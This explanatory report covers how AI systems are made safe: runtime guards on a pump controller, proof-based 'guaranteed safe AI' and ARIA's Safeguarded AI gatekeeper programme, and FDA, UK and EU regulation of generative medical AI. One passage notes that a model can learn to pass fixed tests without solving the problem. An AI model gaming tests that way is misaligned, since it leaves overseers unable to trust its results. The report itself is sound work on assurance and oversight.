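Engineers can verify this guard in the conventional way because each decision depends on two numbers. Whole-number speeds up to 3,000 rpm and pressures up to 16 bar in steps of 0.01 give about 4.8 million combinations, and a computer could test them all. The company can also change the model without repeating those tests, whereas the hospital with the discharge letters would need a new pilot if it changed its model.

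The model's reliability still matters. If it proposes a dangerous speed once in 1,000 times, and the guard misses one dangerous proposal in 10,000, a dangerous speed gets through about once in 19 years. If every proposal were dangerous, one would get through about once a week. The company should record how often the guard steps in and investigate if the number rises. The 19-year figure also assumes that the model and the guard fail independently. A gauge stuck at 5 bar could both lead the model to propose more pressure and disable the guard's second check.

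A guard protects only against the hazards its envelope covers. With only an upper limit, this guard would allow a pump speed of zero, which could leave a hospital without water. The engineers would have to add a minimum pressure and a limit on how quickly the speed may change, since sudden changes cause pressure surges in the pipe. They would also need a backup that is safe on its own. A pump can fall back on a moderate fixed speed, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup must be able to fly and land it.

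### Guards that depend on perception

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guarding AI with simpler components, but they point out that many guards need machine learning just to perceive their surroundings. Their example is a self-driving car, whose guard has to know where the other vehicles are. Pressure, by contrast, can be measured directly with a gauge.

The calculation itself is easy. At 30 metres per second, a car that takes one second to react and slows by 6 metres per second every second needs

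30 × 1 + 30² / (2 × 6) = 105 metres

to stop. Engineers could verify a guard that brakes for any obstacle within that distance as thoroughly as the one on the pump. But if the perception model mistakes a white lorry for sky, the guard will make a correct calculation about an empty road.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest ways to place less trust in perception, such as using diverse components and dividing the operating conditions into small, well-defined sets. The benefit of diversity depends on how often the components fail together. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss one in 100 million. If a shared cause such as fog makes the radar fail in a tenth of the cases where the camera does, both will miss one in 100,000, a thousand times as many. In the radiology tests, groups of three models often agreed on a wrong answer, so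 a second model that reads the same image may add little, and a different kind of sensor would probably help more.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A guard checks actions one at a time during use. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) aim more ambitiously to establish in advance that a system will stay within acceptable limits. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or calculates an upper bound on the probability that the system violates the specification.

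A simplified version of the water main shows how the parts fit together. In this world model, the pressure moves each minute a fifth of the way from its present level *p* towards the level *s* that the pump setting would eventually produce. A disturbance *w*, such as a customer closing a valve, can add up to 0.3 bar:

next pressure = 0.8*p* + 0.2*s* + *w*.

The specification is that the pressure never exceeds 10 bar. Suppose the controller never chooses a value of *s* above 8.5. If the pressure is now 10 bar or less, then a minute later it can be at most

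0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8.5 + 0.3 = 10.

The same reasoning applies to every later minute. Unlike any amount of testing, it shows that if the pressure starts at or below 10 bar, it can never exceed 10 bar in this world model, whatever sequence of settings the controller chooses.

If engineers cannot rule out a larger disturbance but believe it has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in any given minute, the probability of exceeding 10 bar in a year is at most about 0.05%. If the chance is really one in a million, the bound rises to 53%, which is too high to be useful. Engineers cannot easily determine which figure is right by measurement alone, because an event with a one-in-a-billion chance each minute happens about once in 1,900 years.

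AI could make such proofs much easier to produce. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan from May 2026, that finding a proof can be far harder than checking one. For the water main, someone had to discover that 8.5 was low enough, but anyone can check the sum. A generative model could therefore search for a proof, and engineers would have to trust only the small program that checks it. Dalrymple also points out that a model can learn to pass a fixed set of tests without solving the problem, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

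### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Ammann wrote the plan for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has committed £59 million to the idea. The programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple. According to Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's goal was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were working on uses in safety-critical settings by April 2025. ARIA's examples of possible uses included energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

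ARIA has since changed the plan twice. It had intended to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the necessary machine learning, but stopped the selection late in 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he expected many of these abilities to appear in leading models soon anyway, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the money into tools for writing and checking proofs.

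The second change was to the programme's intended uses. ARIA cancelled a second round of funding for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, though existing projects could finish, according to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan had allowed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, in which case a gatekeeper could have offered safer access, but this was no longer possible. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that early international agreement on requiring gatekeepers had become less likely.

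By December 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware in everyday use are secure. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Its results so far are mostly groundwork. One team studying medicine supply interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses. It is now building and testing tools with companies, but ARIA does not report a measured effect on costs or shortages.

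HACMS, an older DARPA programme, provides better evidence that proofs can work. Ammann reports that its verified software components withstood sustained attacks by red teams, including on a crewed helicopter. These components were conventional software, so the result supports using proofs to contain an AI system more than it supports proofs about the AI itself.

### How much a proof is worth

A proof is only as reliable as its world model. If closing a large valve adds 0.6 bar instead of 0.3, the pressure in the water main can reach 10.3 bar even though every line of the proof is correct. The engineers can choose a more pessimistic model that allows for disturbances of up to 0.6 bar. Limiting *s* to 7 then restores the guarantee, but customers get less pressure. Ammann also wants software to check during operation whether observations still fit the world model. A sudden jump of 0.5 bar would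 then show that the original proof no longer applied, and the backup controller could take over.

These remedies work for a pipe because engineers know its physics and can take the necessary measurements in time. A proof about a medical chatbot would need a model of how patients describe their symptoms and what they do with the advice. The simulated patients in the Oxford trial were a simple attempt at such a model, and they predicted real people's behaviour poorly.

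Many harms are also hard to specify exactly, such as leaving out something the GP needs to know. Even an exact limit, such as "never above 10 bar", can involve a choice about how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. No mathematical method can make such choices, but ARIA has sought social scientists to study how the people affected could take part in them.

Ammann accepts that the more proof work AI does, the more people have to trust the specifications and assumptions, and proposes tools to help people find hidden assumptions and unexpected cases. This defence is reasonable because every assurance method, including the hospital's pilot, depends on assumptions, and a proof requires people to write them down. But a specification helps only if somebody can review it. A manager can judge a single pressure limit, but probably not a thousand pages of formulas about a hospital, especially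 if a model drafted them.

Size is another difficulty, because the work of proving a program correct has historically grown much faster than the program. Ammann doubts that anyone could find a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and hopes instead to train AI to find certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that are easy to check. A correct proof can also fail to apply to the system in use, for example if a supplier changes the controller after verification.

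These objections are weaker in cybersecurity, although ARIA did not give them as its reason for turning to that field. A processor conforms to its documentation much more closely than a patient follows advice, and engineers can state many security requirements exactly.

### Which answer suits which use

| Use | Suitable answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown of a plant | Keep the generative model out | Conventional controls can do the job, and engineers can verify them |
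| Setting pump speeds | Runtime guard | The hazard is a quantity that a gauge can measure, and a safe fallback exists |
| Driving in traffic | Guard, with separate evidence about perception | The rule is simple, but the guard may not see the obstacle |
| Writing firewall or encryption code | Proof | Engineers can state much of the specification exactly |
| Discharge letters and medical advice | Tests in the setting and human review, with guards for the parts that software can check | Nobody can fully specify a good answer |

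An organisation may need several of these answers. The water company could let a language model plan maintenance on its business network, put a guard on the pump, and keep all AI out of the emergency shutdown. It would then depend on the firewall between the office and the plant. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall as an early demonstration for ARIA's tools, because power grids and water systems now send over the internet many signals that once travelled on dedicated wires.

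## Regulators' tests before and after release

A company usually needs a regulator's permission to sell software for diagnosing patients, and the regulator has to judge the product before seeing how doctors and patients use it. Regulators in the United States and Britain are now considering whether more of the evidence could come after release, because generative models are hard to test thoroughly in advance and often change once they are in use.

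### Intended use

Whether medical-device law applies to a product depends mainly on its intended use, meaning the general purpose that the people legally responsible for it have in mind. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers this from what they say about the product and how they design and distribute it, according to the agency's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). The same temperature sensor is a medical device if it is sold for detecting fevers but not if it is sold for roasting meat. The intended use also affects how strictly the FDA regulates a device and what its maker has to prove.

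Judging a product by its maker's stated purpose works well when the product does one thing. For example, the FDA generally does not enforce device rules for apps that look up reported interactions between a herb and a drug, because the risk is low. But if a generative model writes the answer, the app might also recommend a different drug, which is treatment advice, or invent an interaction, even though its stated purpose is the same. Similarly, a tool for summarising consultations can add a diagnosis that nobody mentioned.

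Conversation blurs the boundary further because a chatbot may begin with general information and end by telling the user what to do. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has asked whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes such an answer less of an instruction.

Companies can also avoid regulation by the way they describe their products. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but people will still ask it whether to go to hospital. In *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026), lawyers write that some makers of mental-health chatbots are probably avoiding FDA oversight by calling their products wellness tools.

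### What the FDA reviews

The FDA's 2024 paper divides software into three groups.

| How the FDA treats the software | Examples |
|---|---|
| Not a device | Training tools for clinicians, office administration, general advice on healthy living |
| A device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules because the risk is low | Some health reminders and tracking tools for people with chronic diseases |
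| A device that the FDA regulates actively | Software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment for a particular patient |

US law exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, lists the four conditions for this exemption.

1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
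2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It allows the professional to check the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

A tool like Penda's AI Consult, which reads typed notes and gives a reason for each alert, might meet all four conditions in the United States. But the fourth condition concerns what the maker intends professionals to be able to do, and does not require evidence that they do it. The experiments on automation bias suggest that many would not.

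In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its enforcement of device rules for software that advises clinicians, without changing how it interprets the law. It had wanted such software to offer a list of options. It now does not intend to enforce the rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions still counts as a device because a clinician may not have time to check it. Covington notes that the new guidance does not discuss AI directly or cover tools for patients.

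As of September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. It had given "breakthrough" status to two generative tools that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review, Cognita Chest X-Ray in March and Aidoc's First Read in June. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that this status helps a product through review but does not permit its sale.

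Under a pilot called TEMPO, the FDA may let participating companies skip authorisation while they collect and share data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The FDA expects to admit about ten manufacturers in each clinical area and to exclude devices that could pose a serious risk. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO*, the FDA has not specified how much evidence a company needs to join.

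Most of the generative AI that Americans use for health therefore reaches them without FDA review. Commercial chatbots fall outside that review, and Dexcom says its feature that gives glucose sensor users personalised wellness advice does too.

### What the FDA is considering

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The page introducing it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is not guidance and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. The paper says the usual tests may not work because they rely on a representative sample of a device's inputs and outputs. With generative AI, the range of these "may be too large for such testing to be practical", as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026).

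The paper suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A heart-risk score that leaves the decision to a doctor would rank low on independence, and software that prescribes a drug by itself would rank high. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA is considering whether tools for patients are riskier than tools for professionals, since patients may be less able to recognise a bad answer.

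The FDA would model its pre-release tests of a device partly on how doctors qualify. Benchmarks would serve as the exam, covering medical knowledge, safety and communication. "Clinical confirmation" would follow, and the amount would depend on the risk. It could involve running the device on old patient data, running it in a working clinic without affecting anyone's care (shadow deployment), or, for some devices, conducting a full clinical study.

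The comparison with doctors is limited because a doctor who passes an exam has usually also spent years with patients. The models in the Oxford trial could answer exam questions correctly and still fail to help the public. Shadow deployment would not have revealed that problem either, because it tests the model on real cases without anyone acting on the answers.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not specify which generative tools count as devices or how much evidence each level of risk would require. Formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, its action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the agency has received hundreds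 of comments on the new paper.

### The UK's national commission

British device law also depends on what the maker intends a product to do, and the MHRA has confirmed that some tools that only transcribe and summarise are not devices. The NHS's clinical-safety standards cover health software more broadly. In September 2026 a national commission chaired by Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the Kenyan trial, made 44 recommendations for regulating AI in healthcare. The government accepted all of them on 6 October, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that the acceptance does not immediately change the law.

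To address the problem of intended use, *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, by the industry body techUK, recommends that regulators concentrate on the medical functions of a product that has several functions. An AI scribe that also suggests diagnoses could then face strict rules for the suggestions and light ones for the transcript. This is sensible if the functions are separate features, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot, where one text box serves every purpose.

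The commission also wants staged authorisation, in which a product reaches some patients under controlled conditions while its maker gathers more evidence. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* describes a proposed "L plate" system, named after the sign on a British learner driver's car, in which professionals would try new models under close supervision. Other proposals would let the regulator withdraw products that stop working well and penalise their developers.

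Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, justified continuous monitoring by saying that AI products "learn, they adapt, they drift" as they receive new data. That is true of some systems, but a language model in use usually stays the same until its supplier replaces it, even as the patients, users and documents it deals with change. A regulator can require a new test before the model is replaced, but can detect gradual changes in the patients only through monitoring.

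### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers many sectors. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do, or because its purpose is on a list. The list includes deciding who receives public benefits, triaging emergency patients and helping judges research the law. A legal research tool could therefore be high-risk in a court but not in a law firm. The Act treats ordinary chatbots as limited risk, but Tobey and colleagues observe that therapy later turned out to be one of their main uses.

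Providers of high-risk systems have four main duties that bear on safety.

- **Risk management:** they must identify risks throughout the system's life, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them through design before relying on warnings. They must also test against measures and thresholds set in advance.
- **Accuracy and robustness:** the system must reach an appropriate level, which the provider states in the instructions. The Act sets no figure.
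- **Human oversight:** the design must let people understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it.
- **Monitoring after release:** the provider must collect and analyse data on performance for as long as the system is in use.

These duties were due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original August 2026 deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

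The Act also divides duties between the companies and organisations involved.

| Role | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model's provider | The developer of a language model | Document the model and inform those who build on it; for the most capable models, also evaluate them, reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents |
| System's provider | A company that builds an emergency triage tool on the model | Carry out the four duties above, have the system assessed and report serious incidents |
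| Deployer | The hospital that uses the tool | Follow the instructions, assign trained people with authority to oversee it, monitor it and report problems to the provider |

The model provider's duties began to apply in August 2025, so the delay mainly affects the other two. A deployer can also become a system provider. A hospital that set up a general-purpose chatbot to triage emergency patients would change the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one. It would then take on the system provider's duties for a model it could not inspect.

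### Incidents and who reports them

Investigating a mistake requires a record of it. The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. For a tool that drafts discharge letters, useful logs would include the model version, the records it received, the draft and the signed letter. Without the last two, nobody could tell whether the model or the doctor introduced an error.

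Laws differ on which mistakes organisations must report.

| Scheme | Who reports | What counts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | System's provider | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; shorter for deaths and critical infrastructure |
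| US device rules | Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if repeated | Usually 30 days |
| US device rules | Hospitals and similar facilities, but not doctors' offices | Deaths and serious injuries | 10 working days |
| UK Yellow Card | Patients and health staff, voluntarily | Suspected problems with a medical device, including near misses | None |

In the EU, reports of injuries from medical devices go through device law instead. The false diabetes diagnosis in London caused no serious harm, so it would probably not count as a serious incident under the AI Act, but it revealed a fault that could have injured another patient. The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme could take a report of such a near miss if the tool counted as a medical device.

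However, many clinicians do not know that Yellow Card covers AI devices, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, which summarises the 761 responses to the national commission's call for evidence. A nurse who has reported side effects of drugs for years may never think of reporting a bad AI summary. To report one, the nurse must also notice the mistake and suspect the software. Respondents widely supported a central reporting system for AI incidents, which would help staff who don't know where to send a report but would not help them notice errors.

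### When the supplier updates the model

A device built on another company's model can change even if the device's manufacturer does nothing. FDA guidance on bought-in software says a manufacturer that uses such software "generally gives up software life cycle control" but remains responsible for the device's safety. The FDA noted in 2024 that it had never authorised an AI device that continues to learn in use.

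Regulators prefer to address this with a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them, and the regulator approves the plan in advance. For the discharge letters, a plan might allow a new model version if it omits at most 2% of necessary follow-up on a fixed set of records and clinicians check its first 300 letters. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* reports that the FDA already accepts such plans for some devices and that the UK commission recommends them. Under a similar rule in the EU AI Act, changes outside the original assessment can require a new one if they affect compliance or the system's purpose.

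A manufacturer can carry out the plan only if it knows the model has changed. The FDA has asked whether contracts and technical controls could ensure that it does. A manufacturer could, for example, run the same few hundred prompts every night and compare the answers. That would reveal a large change in behaviour, but probably not a rare new failure.

The FDA has also proposed a voluntary file in which a model's developer would give the agency confidential information that device makers could refer to in their applications. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive compared this to how a gel capsule maker can give the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug company. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), and device makers would still have to prove their own products are safe. A developer that earns little from medicine may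 see no reason to submit one.

### Singapore's voluntary pilot

Singapore has tried to improve testing without making it compulsory. Its Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications came from several industries, including banking and healthcare, and one summarised medical reports for a hospital.

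Teams found it hard to decide what to test, because general benchmarks were of little use in judging a particular application. Suitable test data rarely existed, so teams had to create their own. Testing only the final answer could miss faults in earlier steps, such as the search for documents. Many teams used a language model to score the answers, which saved time, but people had to check the scoring carefully.

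The AI Verify Foundation, which ran the pilot with a government agency, reports that participants wanted more training, common standards, accreditation for testers and cheaper tools. They also said two testers who examine the same system should reach the same result. That is a reasonable minimum for a regulator considering the use of outside testers, as the FDA is, but current methods do not guarantee it.

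The agency also drafted a starter kit of voluntary guidelines for testing applications for four risks, which are hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial attack. These match many of the failures in law offices and office software, such as invented cases and leaked emails, but none clearly covers a fluent, accurate letter that leaves out a necessary blood test. The pilot shows that such testing is possible, but its participants volunteered, so it doesn't show that careless companies would pay for it.

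### Evidence before release or monitoring after it

The case for requiring strict evidence before release draws on the record of earlier AI devices. Tobey and colleagues describe a study of roughly 1,000 AI devices that the FDA had cleared. Most of the recalled devices from publicly traded companies had never been clinically tested, and many recalls came within a year of clearance. One of the researchers said that if nobody has tested AI on people, "then people become the test". Companies also have less reason to look for faults once a product is selling. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but that this is "not always happening".

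A test before release cannot reproduce every setting, and patients who could benefit have to wait for it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that would profit from faster approval, but testing does delay access. The Kenyan trial needed thousands of patients to test for a large benefit, and its model is already out of date.

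Rare harms make the choice difficult. Suppose a tool seriously harms one patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 patients would have only a 26% chance of including such a case, so some harms will be discovered only after release. If staff recognise and report one harm in 20, and the regulator investigates after three reports, an average of 60 patients will have been harmed by then. If close supervision raised the share reported to half, the number would fall to six. Earlier release is therefore much easier to defend with supervision like the UK's proposed L plates than with a voluntary reporting scheme alone.

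The FDA's two scales, independence and severity, do not directly measure how soon anyone would notice a mistake. A radiologist who checks a drafted report against the X-ray may catch an error the same day. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone at home that a headache can wait, clinicians may never learn what it said. Monitoring would probably miss that harm, so the maker should have to test the chatbot with real users before release.
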